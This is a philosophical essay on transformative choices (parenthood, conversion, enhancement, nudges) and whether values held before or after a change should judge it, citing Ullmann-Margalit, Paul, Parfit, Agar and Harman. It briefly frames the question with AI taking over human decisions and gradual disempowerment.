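# Whose judgment counts when a change to human agency also changes human values

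## The problem: a change that alters the people who judge it

Some changes alter the values by which people judge them. Having a child, converting to a religion or moving to another country can do this to one person, and a new institution can do it to a whole society over a few decades. People may then judge such a change one way beforehand and the opposite way in retrospect, even though neither judgment rests on a factual error or bad reasoning. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in individual lives. It also arises in a handover of control, in which AI systems take over decisions that humans used to make, because people who have lived with the handover for years may value different things from the people who agreed to it.

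In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they were parents, and he did not want to become like them. Eventually he had a child, became boring in just the way his friends had, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person preferred not to have New Person's preferences, but New Person has them and approves of having them. She responds to the question of whether he chose right with further questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

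The man correctly predicted that parenthood would make him boring, so his trouble was not a bad forecast. Asking which of his preferences he stands behind doesn't help much either, although philosophers often settle conflicts between a person's desires this way. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and it seems fair to side with the wish against the craving. But Old Person and New Person each stand behind their own tastes, so appealing to second-order preferences only gives each of them the verdict he already had.

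### The input that goes missing

On the ordinary model of rational choice, the chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives every outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two and adds up the results. The rational option is the one with the highest total, its expected value:

EV(option) = P(outcome 1) × V(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × V(outcome 2) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates expected value with a $100 bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning. A win brings $105, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = $2.50. Not betting has an expected value of zero, so someone who maximises expected value bets. A more cautious person might use the maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcome of each option, and decline the bet. Both rules require people to know what the outcomes are worth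 to them.

For most decisions they do know. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”*, an essay on Ullmann-Margalit's work, gives the example of planning a week's groceries. The shopper's tastes stay the same while she weighs them against prices and her bank balance. Ullmann-Margalit thinks of decision theory as a theory of such middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics holds for middle-sized objects. Very small decisions fall outside it because nobody has a reason to take one of two identical boxes of cornflakes over the other. Very big decisions fall outside it for the more troubling reason that the choice will change the values used to make it.

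Suppose, using invented numbers, that Old Person values a childless life at 10 and life as a boring parent at 4, while New Person values them the other way round. Suppose too that parenthood is certain to turn Old Person into New Person. The formula then favors staying childless if V stands for Old Person's values, and having a child if it stands for New Person's. It has no rule for choosing between them. Better forecasts would not provide one, because in this example the man already knows everything about his future that a forecast could tell him.

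In *Opting*, an earlier version of her essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit describes the change as the exchange of one "rationality base" for another, meaning the beliefs and desires against which a person assesses whether an action is rational. She separates three levels at which a shift could occur. The top level consists of general principles such as "maximise expected value", which may well survive the change. The bottom level consists of particular probabilities and values, which shift all the time. When a shift there starts from one new observation, a person can calculate, and so predict, its effects on the rest of her beliefs. The middle level is the way a person comes to assign values and read evidence in the first place. A big decision disturbs this level, and Ullmann-Margalit compares the result to a gestalt switch, in which the parts of a picture suddenly regroup into a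 different figure. The chooser knows that a new base is coming but cannot work out from the old one what it will contain.

She concludes that rational choice, in the usual sense of optimal choice, does not cover these cases. She does not conclude that people who make such choices are irrational, since there may be no rational way to make them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also attributes decision theory's difficulty with these cases to changes in people's preferences and values.

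The reluctant father only partly fits her account. He foresaw his new tastes fairly well, and his difficulty was that they conflicted with his old ones. Someone else might have no idea what they will come to value. These two difficulties often occur together, but an answer to one may not answer the other.

### Not knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul has done the most to develop the problem of the unknown. Her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), which summarizes her book, defines a transformative experience as one that changes a person in two ways. It is epistemically transformative because it teaches the person what a new kind of experience is like, which she could not have learned without having it. It is personally transformative because it changes a core preference or how she defines the kind of person she is.

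An experience can be new to someone without changing who she is. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast. Some people adore durian and others find it repulsive. The traveller has never tasted it, so she cannot judge how much she would value it or choose the fruit she prefers. But she will be much the same person after breakfast, so she may as well flip a coin.

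Paul's main example comes from *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book, in which someone gets a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have already accepted. They report that life has a purpose it never had before, and that they cannot explain this to a mere human. She can't choose by comparing what the two lives would be like, because she has no access to what life as a vampire is like. Nor can she simply take her friends' word for it, because they now have vampires' preferences, and the brutality of the bite may have twisted their desires. This last worry raises Ullmann-Margalit's question again, since all the witnesses are New Persons.

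Paul thinks that parenthood has the same structure. She imagines a woman with enough money, good health and a willing partner, who only has to decide whether she wants a child. The woman would naturally compare life with the child to life without, but according to Paul she cannot imagine the most important part, her attachment to that particular child, until the child exists. Some parents find that the balance of joy and difficulty does not suit them. Others are taken by surprise, and becoming a parent then changes them so that they welcome what has happened. Paul advises people to stop comparing the two lives and ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

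Her critics doubt that the values are as inaccessible as she supposes. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate them. They imagine a mystery box. Everybody who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, uses the real case of Mike May, who partly regained his sight through an operation after 43 years of blindness. Beforehand, May might have given a 50% chance to finding sight thrilling, 35% to finding it confusing and depressing, 10% to finding it frightening, and so on. He had been thrilled, confused and frightened before, so he could put a rough value on each. Chang adds that how sight feels was a small part of what was at stake for May. Closeness to his family and independence in daily tasks mattered more, and he could assess those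 while still blind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that a person who decides in this way no longer decides on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that borrowing other people's valuations is not an authentic way to choose one's own life. Paul may be right about authenticity, but that does not show that the sum is impossible. For parenthood, at least, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, because a prospective parent can talk to a great many parents.

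Their success is limited, however, because removing ignorance makes big decisions easier without resolving the conflict of values. Suppose that May's estimates were excellent, or that the reluctant father could learn from a survey exactly how satisfied he would be. He would then know New Person's values as well as his own, but he would still have two sets of numbers and no rule for choosing between them.

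### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways people arrive at changes of this size. The way they arrive affects whether anyone judges the change before it happens.

Opting is the deliberate kind of change. The person makes a choice knowing that it will transform her core beliefs and desires, and that she cannot reverse it, or can do so only with prohibitive losses. The option she rejects stays on her mind, and she may later measure the success of her life against it. Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who must become either a concert pianist or a mathematician.

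A convert knows that her life is about to change but does not feel that she has a choice. St Paul, for example, did not weigh Christianity against the alternatives. Afterwards, a convert typically regards her earlier life as wrong or wicked, whereas someone who opted may regard hers only as an option she turned down. An observer may be unable to tell conversion from opting. Gustav Mahler's change of religion removed an obstacle to his career, and Ullmann-Margalit thinks that cases like his may be closer to opting than to conversion.

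A person drifts when she makes a series of small decisions that turn out, in retrospect, to have changed her life. She knows each time that she is deciding something, but none of the decisions looks big when she makes it. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that growing commitment can lock someone into a career or a marriage without any definite decision. They also reported a study in which lawbreakers had often arrived at a life of crime in the same way. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that some drifters deceive themselves, since an informed spectator could sometimes have told them where the first step led.

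A single change can combine these routes. An emigrant may choose to leave with full awareness of what she is doing, and her values may then change gradually without her deciding that they should. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves* mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they have joined.

Ullmann-Margalit advises people who want to make a big decision reasonably to break it into several smaller, undramatic, reversible steps. A woman unsure about marrying a man might live with him for a while. An academic offered a chair in a country she has never visited might arrange to teach there for a term, then stay for a year with her family, before deciding. By then, Ullmann-Margalit remarks, the academic will probably no longer see the move as a big decision.

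Taking small steps is sensible advice, but small steps are also how people drift. The academic who decides after the year abroad is not quite the person who hesitated before the first term, and the move may no longer look big partly because she has already begun to change. If every step shifts her values a little, she judges the next step by values that the earlier steps have shaped. She could approve each stage and end up somewhere she would have refused at the outset. Whatever the size of the steps, a careful trial differs from drift only if someone keeps the whole path in view and going back remains a real possibility at each stage, without getting steadily harder.

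### Learning a fact or changing a value

So far the argument has assumed that New Person differs from Old Person in more than what he knows. A preference change here means a change in what someone wants or values that is not just a change in beliefs about the facts. The difference is clear in simple cases. Someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer the left one once she learns that it has won, but her values haven't changed, because she wanted a winning ticket all along.

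Standard rational choice theory treats every case like the lottery ticket. According to *A model of non-informational preference change*, it usually assumes that a person's fundamental preferences are fixed and that her preferences between options change only because she learns something. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares this assumption with more permissive accounts. Classical conditioning attributes every change in preference to new information. Jeffrey conditioning also lets a person's prior beliefs change, but her fundamental desires stay fixed. Only generalised conditioning lets those desires change.

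Observation alone will rarely show which account is right, because a determined theorist can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change in circumstances. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker did this for heroin addiction in 1977. On their account, the addict has always wanted euphoria, but each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so he uses more and more heroin. A theorist could likewise say that the reluctant father always wanted contentment and found a new source of it. That description fits his behavior but leaves out that he once viewed this source of contentment with distaste.

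It can also be hard to tell whether a person's tastes have changed at all. People may have to discover their own tastes, and *Preference Discovery* bases a model and an experiment on the assumption that they do so through experience. When the traveller finally eats the durian and loves it, she may have discovered a liking she always had, or she may have just acquired it. She will order it again in either case, so her choice doesn't show which happened.

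Information can also change values without giving any reason to change them. Suppose a sociable woman reads a letter about a death in the family and no longer wants company. The news is not evidence that parties are less enjoyable than she thought. It changed her more the way an injury would. In Paul's cases both processes occur together, as a person learns what the experience is like and what she learns then changes what she cares about.

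If New Person has only learned that a quiet domestic life is pleasant, he knows something Old Person did not, and his verdict corrects the earlier one. If he has come to care about different things, his verdict is not a correction just because it came later. We could try to find out which has happened by telling Old Person everything New Person knows and seeing whether he agrees. But if Paul is right about epistemic transformation, nobody can carry out this test in full, because some of that knowledge comes only from the experience, which also changes his values.

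### Four places to judge from

From the before-standpoint, Old Person judges a change by the values people hold before it happens. Chang takes the default view in standard theory to be a version of this, in which present preferences already allow for what the chooser expects to want later. From the after-standpoint, New Person judges the change by the values people hold after it. A third standard is the verdict of an idealised judge, an imagined version of the person or an imagined observer who has full information and makes no errors of reasoning. From the cross-generational standpoint, the standard is the values of people born at different times, some of whom grew up under the change.

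Some proposals combine standpoints. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, for example, gives each of a person's earlier and later selves a weight and adds up their weighted values. It is a separate question whether such methods also work for a society. Ullmann-Margalit discussed only personal decisions and set aside those made in an official role that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. The reluctant father chose for himself, but when a society changes its institutions, many of the people whose values will change have no say, and some are not yet born.

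Agency is the capacity of people, alone or together, to form aims and steer events by them. Most transformations leave it in place. New Person cannot undo his child's existence, but if he were miserable he could say so, warn his friends and rearrange the rest of his life. A change that takes away agency can remove the ability to object or to go back. This can happen by degrees, as in gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, with no single takeover. Ullmann-Margalit's advice to proceed by reversible steps then fails at some point, because a step is reversible only while somebody has the power to reverse it. The after-standpoint also becomes harder to consult, because silence may mean that people are content with the change or that they can no longer object to it.

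## Judging from before the change

A person can make a choice using only the values she has at the time. Old Person, the man who hesitated to have a child, could predict New Person's contentment, but the prediction could sway him only as far as he already cared about that contentment. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) applies this argument to radical human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities far beyond their present range. He finds it plausible that people facing such a choice can act only on their current desires and values. He contrasts this view with a manifesto by Ted Chu, who wants humanity to serve cosmic evolution by creating non-biological beings that would outgrow humans. Blackford asks why anybody should adopt this goal unless it contributes to something she already values. The same question applies to an appeal to the values she will hold later.

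The argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the earlier values should prevail over the later ones. It concerns the values a person decides with, and those values may include concern for her later self. People save for retirement without knowing how they will want to spend the money, because they want their older selves to be content on their own terms. Someone could judge a change entirely by her earlier values and still give her later preferences great weight. Defenders of judging from before the change therefore need a further reason, and they usually argue that a standard fixed in advance stays the same whatever the change does to the people who live through it.

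### The Russian and the pod people

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case of someone who acts on this reason. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, quotes his explanation: "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses them, she is to think of the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent, and she refuses because she made her promise to the young man and believes that only he could release her.

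Parfit thinks the wife has understood something true about people. On his theory, a person's survival over time consists in overlapping psychological connections, such as memories and lasting character traits. When these connections become weak enough, he speaks of an earlier and a later self. The middle-aged husband then cannot cancel his wife's promise to his earlier self, just as he could not cancel a promise she had made to someone who has since died.

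Beck uses Parfit's own theory to challenge the example. Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the middle-aged landowner counts as someone else, the young man signed away someone else's inheritance. The wife has also aged, perhaps by twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, projects and other traits, so he keeps some connection to the young man and some of his right to release her.

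So the young man's authority is hard to justify whether or not he and the landowner are the same person. If they are, the landowner seems entitled to change his mind, as people generally are. If they are not, the young man was giving away land that would never be his. He might answer that no landlord has a right to such estates anyway. That could be true, but it is a claim about justice, and it would be just as strong if he had first come to believe it at sixty.

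His claim that he would cease to exist is also somewhat doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people treated moral character and personality as the most central to the self, which fits his attachment to his ideals. But the participants also saw unwelcome changes as more drastic than welcome ones. If the Russian had expected to become a more devoted socialist, he would be unlikely to have asked his wife to treat him as dead. His claim may partly express how much he dislikes the man he might become. Doctors and courts face a version of his dispute over advance directives, in which people give instructions for a time when they may be unable to decide.

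The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses a more extreme story, the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells his version in its review of his 2014 book, *Truly Human Enhancement*. Aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping humans, who keep their memories but acquire the aliens' values. The changed humans can no longer love, and they have no ambition or faith. They also no longer suffer from rejection or failure, they cooperate more easily, and they try to persuade everyone else to join them.

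In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) argues that people should not welcome the change even if they are convinced that they would have "very positive experiences as pod aliens". He thinks it appropriate to give priority to the attitudes they have before a transformation over those they expect to have after it. His book, as Blackford quotes it, defines a transformative change as one that "warrants a significant change" in how someone evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. The word "warrants" matters because it implies that a pod person who sees no value in love need not be reasoning badly, since love may really be worth little to a being of that kind.

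According to McBain's (2014) *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, Agar calls many such changes rationally irreversible. Someone who has gone through one may no longer be able to see that it was an error. This may have happened to a neighbour in Paul's vampire story. She was a Buddhist vegetarian until a vampire bit her against her will, and now she loves being a vampire. If someone can come to approve of a change that began with an assault, approval alone is poor evidence that the change was good. For the same reason, some proposals for AI systems that can alter their users' preferences tie the system to the preferences users had at the start.

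Agar does not always side with the earlier self. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), a reply to the philosopher John Danaher, he says that parents should not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, even if the child argues for it persuasively. The future adult will be better informed and would probably reject the choice. Agar does not think ordinary adults should likewise defer to the cleverer beings they could become, because most children want to grow up, whereas most adults do not expect to undergo radical enhancement. He says adults who did expect it should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves would know.

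This answer does little to help an adult who is still deciding whether to undergo enhancement. Whether she expects the change depends on what she decides, so she can't use that expectation to choose between her present judgment and her future one. The child's case seems to depend instead on the child wanting to become an adult and having some idea of what adults do.

### Whether people know enough beforehand

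Even if the earlier values should prevail, people may be unable to apply them to a life they have never lived. Paul argues that someone who cannot know what an experience is like cannot judge its value for her, and so cannot rationally choose whether to have it.

Dougherty and colleagues deny that people must know what an experience is like to know its value. Everybody can tell that a year of isolation in a maximum-security prison would be bad, though hardly anyone knows what it is like. Dougherty and colleagues also think the argument would rule out far too many rational decisions. A woman who accepts her first date has a small chance of becoming a parent because of it. If she could not assign a value to parenthood, she could not rationally decide whether to go.

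Dougherty and colleagues describe a mystery box that everyone is glad to have tried, which is meant to show that testimony can supply the missing value. Two other sources they describe are behavior and resemblance. Anyone watching a dog race along a beach, chase a seagull and wag its tail can see that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what being a dog is like. Similarly, someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce has good reason to expect to dislike Vegemite once she hears that it is intensely salty and savory.

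But people who try the mystery box presumably keep the tastes they had before, while people who become vampires do not. When a changed person says she is satisfied, she is judging her new life by her new values, and a judgment from before the change has to use the old ones. Old Person can still learn a lot from his friends if he listens to the facts and ignores the enthusiasm. They tell him that they stay in most evenings and talk about schools, and he can decide for himself how much he values such an evening. His estimate will leave out whatever he could grasp only by being a father, including, if Paul is right, the love he would have for his particular child.

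The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with relying on statistics, which it takes from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose that half of all women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. If one woman in five declines, the rate among the others must be 60%, since 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%. A woman who plans to decline should not use the overall figure to predict her experience. Moss argues that even a woman who cannot rule out belonging to the exceptional group does not know that her chance is 50%. With a change as complex as parenthood, perhaps nobody is sure which traits put people in an exceptional group.

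Moss's point is about knowledge, but a decision requires only a reasonable estimate. A woman who has no idea whether she will have an epidural can sensibly start from 50% and revise it when she finds out. It is risky to treat the average as settled when there are signs that one is unusual, and Old Person's distaste for parental life might be such a sign.

Paul's remaining objection is that people who rely on survey data to make a choice choose inauthentically. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one because the data show that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing odd in it, since Anne has only revised a belief about what would satisfy her. In their view, authenticity may require a person to aim at satisfying her own preferences, but it doesn't require her to use her imagination to find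 out what would satisfy them.

They are right if Anne's preferences stay the same. But if motherhood would replace them, she can learn from the survey that a later Anne will be satisfied, but not whether the life would satisfy the preferences she has now. Paul's discomfort seems justified in that case, because Anne is being asked to serve preferences she doesn't yet have.

Testimony also requires that somebody has already made the change. Blackford points out that people considering medicine or parenthood have role models and self-help books, while nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. Some societies can learn from others that changed earlier, but the first to change has no such examples. Even without testimony, people may know enough to decide if they know that staying as they are would be terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rachel McKinnon's argument that a trans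 person with severe depression can rationally choose to transition without knowing exactly what life afterwards will be like. Judgment from before the change is strongest in such cases, because the person choosing knows the life she wants to leave better than anyone else does.

### Predicting one's own values

People may also misjudge how much they themselves will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the previous ten years or how much they expected them to change in the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. If people in their forties accurately report how much they changed over the last decade, then people in their thirties underestimate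 how much they will change over the next one.

This kind of comparison depends heavily on memory. People may exaggerate how different they used to be, perhaps because they like to think they have matured, and that would produce the same gap even if their predictions were accurate. The best test would follow the same people for ten years and compare what each predicted with what happened. Averages also hide the direction of change. Someone could correctly predict how much her values will change but be wrong about the direction.

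The illusion, if it is real, would not have misled the Russian, who expected his ideals to fade and took precautions. It is more dangerous for people who see no need for precautions, because they may agree to something irreversible on the assumption that they will still want what they want now. Ullmann-Margalit's drifters are especially exposed, since none of their small decisions prompts them to ask how they might change.

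### Would this standard have frozen the past?

The before-standpoint may also give too much power to whatever people happen to value at the time. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises this objection against Agar. The reviewer imagines Romans who feared that Christians, because they loved everyone, would welcome barbarians into the empire. White southerners defended segregation as the basis of an orderly society, and in the year the Body Snatchers film came out, many Americans thought that Communists had been brainwashed. All of them saw a threat to their fundamental values, and the reviewer wonders whether Agar is in a comparable position. Blackford similarly argues that if earlier generations had seen what was coming, they might well have blocked changes in values that people now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war.

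These examples rely on the reader's approval of what happened, and the reader is a New Person. A Roman who worshipped the old gods would not have accepted the spread of Christianity as proof that he was wrong. The objection therefore refutes the before-standpoint only if we assume that people judge better after the change. Still, defenders of the before-standpoint face an uncomfortable choice. They can say that segregationists were right, by the only standard available to them, to resist integration. Or they can say that some values deserve no authority even if people held them before the change, but then they need a way to tell which values those are.

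Segregation also shows why it is a mistake to assume that a society shared one set of values before a change. Black southerners were part of southern society, and by the values they already held, segregation was wrong. Defenders of segregation could present integration as an attack on the region's values only by leaving Black southerners out. Anyone who judges a change by a society's earlier values has to count everyone the change will affect, and those people will often disagree.

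Blackford doubts that judging by current values must lead to stagnation. It would if people wanted above all to keep their values as they are, but few do. Many people in liberal democracies value openness to new ideas, including ideas that may change what they value, so they can approve of a change without knowing where it will take them. But openness has limits. The Russian might have been happy for his tastes in music, food and friends to change, provided that he still gave away the land. Someone whose openness had no limits would have no reason to refuse the pods.

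### Wanting a value one does not yet have

People can also be open to a particular new value. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how someone can act on a value she only partly grasps. A student might take a course in classical music because she wants to learn to love it. She can't yet hear most of what her teacher hears, and some evenings she would rather listen to something else. She keeps going because she senses something worth loving in the music, and she gradually comes to see what it is. Using Callard's terms, Blackford contrasts aspiration with adventure. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" expects to change but is not trying to acquire any particular value.

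When someone aspires to new values, her judgment before the change still counts in part. The student already wants to become a music lover, so she can decide by what she values now, without being told that her later self will be pleased. But she cannot judge by her present ear whether she has succeeded, so she relies on her teacher and on the listener she hopes to become. Before the change, she gives her later self authority over this one matter. This also explains Agar's example of children better than his appeal to what people expect. Most children want to be adults and have watched adults closely, so they have some reason to accept an adult's view of their choices.

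This authority covers only what the person was aiming at. If the student comes to love Schubert and also to despise her old friends, her love of Schubert fulfils her plan but her contempt does not, even if she now approves of it. Similarly, Old Person may have aspired to be a good father, but he never aspired to be boring, so nothing he wanted supports New Person's contentment with being boring.

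Blackford concludes that radical enhancement is, for now, closer to adventure than to aspiration, because nobody has yet lived a radically enhanced life. Adventurers can reasonably accept surprises, but they usually stay within some bounds of safety. He recommends proceeding in moderate steps, taking stock regularly, and limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, judged by current values.

### What an earlier judgment can settle

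A judgment made before a change can establish whether people agreed to it, what they hoped to gain and what they would have counted as a loss. Nobody can reliably recover this information afterwards if the change also alters how people remember their reasons. An earlier judgment can also justify refusing a change. Agar, for example, says his own values make it imprudent for him to become a chimpanzee or a posthuman (a being enhanced beyond the human range), though he sees nothing objectively inferior about being either.

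For the same reason, the judgment does not show that people who live after a change are worse off, or that they must live by the old standard. Agar accepts the first point for children born into a society of posthumans, who would never have had the human values he wants to protect. The Russian could tell his wife what he wanted and why. That gave her a reason to hesitate when he later asked for the land back, but it could not show that he had become corrupt.

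Anyone judging from before the change also has to specify which change they are judging. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes reaching radical enhancement through many moderate steps over generations. Each generation would treat the abilities it inherits as normal and add a little more. Brennan requires every enhancement to be moderate compared with the recipient's own baseline, measured from the age of two. Some enhancements would have to come before birth or in early childhood. No individual would then experience a radical change, although the last generation would look radically enhanced to the first.

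Agar argues that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly, because the person can foresee where it leads. That answers gradual change within a single life, but in Brennan's scheme the change spans generations and no one lives through all of it. The first generation might reject the final result, while each later generation might approve the next step, judging only that step by the values it has by then. All of them would be judging from before a change, so such a judgment means little until someone specifies whose values it uses and how much of the change it covers.

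## Judging from after the change

People who have lived through a change know things about it that nobody could fully have told them beforehand, such as how their days go now, which of the losses they feared happened, and how much they minded. They also have to live with the result. New Person will be a father for decades, so it may seem odd to let the distaste of Old Person, who only had to imagine fatherhood, decide whether the choice was right.

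Knowing about a result and having to live with it are both reasons for listening to someone, but they support different conclusions. If a patient wakes from an operation in pain and thinks the operation was a mistake, her doctors should relieve the pain whether or not she is right. She has a claim on them because what happens next affects her, but only her knowledge could make her a good judge of the decision to operate.

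Public policy often appeals to people's own judgments. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. Examples include text messages that remind patients to take their pills and rules that enrol employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains that the goal is people's welfare and that their own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it.

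Most of Sunstein's examples involve no conflict between earlier and later judgments. Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's pension plan, and she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets help him quit. Sunstein thinks cases like Ted's are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% said they did.

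Jonathan is a harder case. He liked to phone his friends while driving to work until a series of vivid warnings put him off. Now he is glad he stopped, and cannot imagine why anyone would do something so dangerous. He approves of the result only now that the warnings have changed his mind, so the standard favors them only if his later judgment is the one that counts.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

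People also reason from later approval in their own decisions. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a movie. She realised that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and concluded that she should work. This reasoning looks good, but it could lead other people to conclusions that are much harder to accept.

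Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who is considering whether to conceive a child. The girl knows that motherhood would be easier later and that having a baby now would damage her education, but also that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. In another of Harman's cases, parents must decide whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, which would let him grow up in the hearing world. If they refuse it, he will probably become a happy deaf adult whose friendships and character owe much to his deafness. His parents will love the man he has become and be glad that they refused. Does it follow that the girl should conceive now and that Stevie's parents should refuse the implant?

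Harman first excludes cases in which the later gladness would be a mistake. Someone could take a drug that made her delighted with terrible choices, or misleading evidence could convince an explorer that a wasted expedition had been worthwhile. Stevie's parents and the young mother would be under no such illusion. With those cases excluded, the argument runs as follows:

1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and my preference will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
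2. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse at judging facts or values, then I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Harman calls the second premise Reflection for Desires. It resembles a principle about belief that some philosophers accept. If I know that tomorrow, with evidence at least as good as today's, I will reasonably be 90% confident that a bridge is unsafe, then I should be 90% confident now, because my self tomorrow is in effect an expert. Harman thinks this could be right for beliefs, since beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because who we love can change.

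The mother can admit at thirty that her life would have gone better if she had waited. She still doesn't wish that she had, because the child she loves would then never have existed. That preference is reasonable at thirty, but at fourteen she has no child to love and so lacks the reason for it. The second premise is therefore false. Her choice will create the attachment that makes her glad of it, but she cannot use that attachment to justify the choice before she has it.

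Stevie's case is more controversial because Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear, which many deaf people reject. But she doesn't need this assumption to refute the second premise. She only needs to deny that Stevie's parents are required to prefer leaving him deaf, and the fourteen-year-old's case would be a sufficient counterexample on its own.

A simpler explanation might be that the reasoning fails because it supports both options. If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, love that child, and be glad she waited. Harman agrees that this is a problem but doesn't think it is the whole mistake. People tend to infer that if they will be glad either way, either choice is reasonable, and for the fourteen-year-old this is false. Comparing the strength of the two feelings doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who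 is only just coping and knows a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would love that child intensely, while prudently stopping at four would give her only mild satisfaction.

Harman still regards expected gladness as evidence in ordinary cases. She will be glad that she worked on her paper because working on it really was the better option. But expected gladness is not good evidence when it would come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Her example of the second case is someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority. If she joins the Army Reserves, she will become tough and respectful and will value those traits. Harman thinks it would be bad reasoning to enlist because she will later be glad she did.

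The young mother is glad that she had her child, yet she can say that waiting would have been better. Anyone who consults people after a change should therefore ask whether it was for the better as well as whether they would undo it. This may not help with the recruit, who could say that the change was for the better and that she would not undo it, because she now judges by a soldier's values. Harman relies on a notion of what is better in all the ways a person should care about. This notion is easy to apply to the young mother, who cared about her education before and still does, but much harder to apply when a change has altered what a person thinks she should care about.

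### Why people seldom regret what made them

In *The View from Here* (2013), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that someone who affirms a thing unconditionally tends to be committed to affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist. The mother's love for her child therefore commits her to affirming the conception, even if the decision to conceive was wrong. Wallace finds the same pattern in Bernard Williams's story of Gauguin, a painter who abandons his family for his art. If the painter succeeds and his life comes to revolve around his work, he may be unable on balance to regret leaving. Wallace denies that this justifies the painter's choice.

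One could try to stop the spread by affirming the child's existence while taking no view of the events that led to it. Wallace accepts that this attitude is coherent but doubts that people's deepest attachments work this way. He may not be right about everyone, but many parents would probably find the attitude hard to maintain.

The effect becomes very large when an event changes a whole society. In *La Révolution est un bloc?*, a reply to Wallace, Lenman considers the two world wars. They were terrible, and it would have been better if they had never happened, but he thinks it may be difficult to seriously wish for that. The wars moved enormous numbers of young people around, which affected whom they met and had children with. Somebody who would not exist without the Second World War can condemn it without reservation and still be unable to wish it away. Almost any sufficiently large change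 will create such people, whatever its merits, so their reluctance to wish it away is very weak evidence of whether it was a good idea.

### When a nudge changes the judge

A policymaker who can influence what people value can also influence whether they later approve of the policy. In one of Sunstein's examples, an employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. Mary seems to have had no preference until the default created one. Sunstein accepts that the employer cannot use her approval to choose between these plans, although that test would rule out a plan she would end up disliking.

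In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend this worry to transformative experiences. People who make a life-changing decision might be happy whichever way they choose, in which case their own judgments cannot identify a single best option. Paul and Sunstein suggest that direct measures of welfare may settle such cases, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the goods in two very different lives can be compared.

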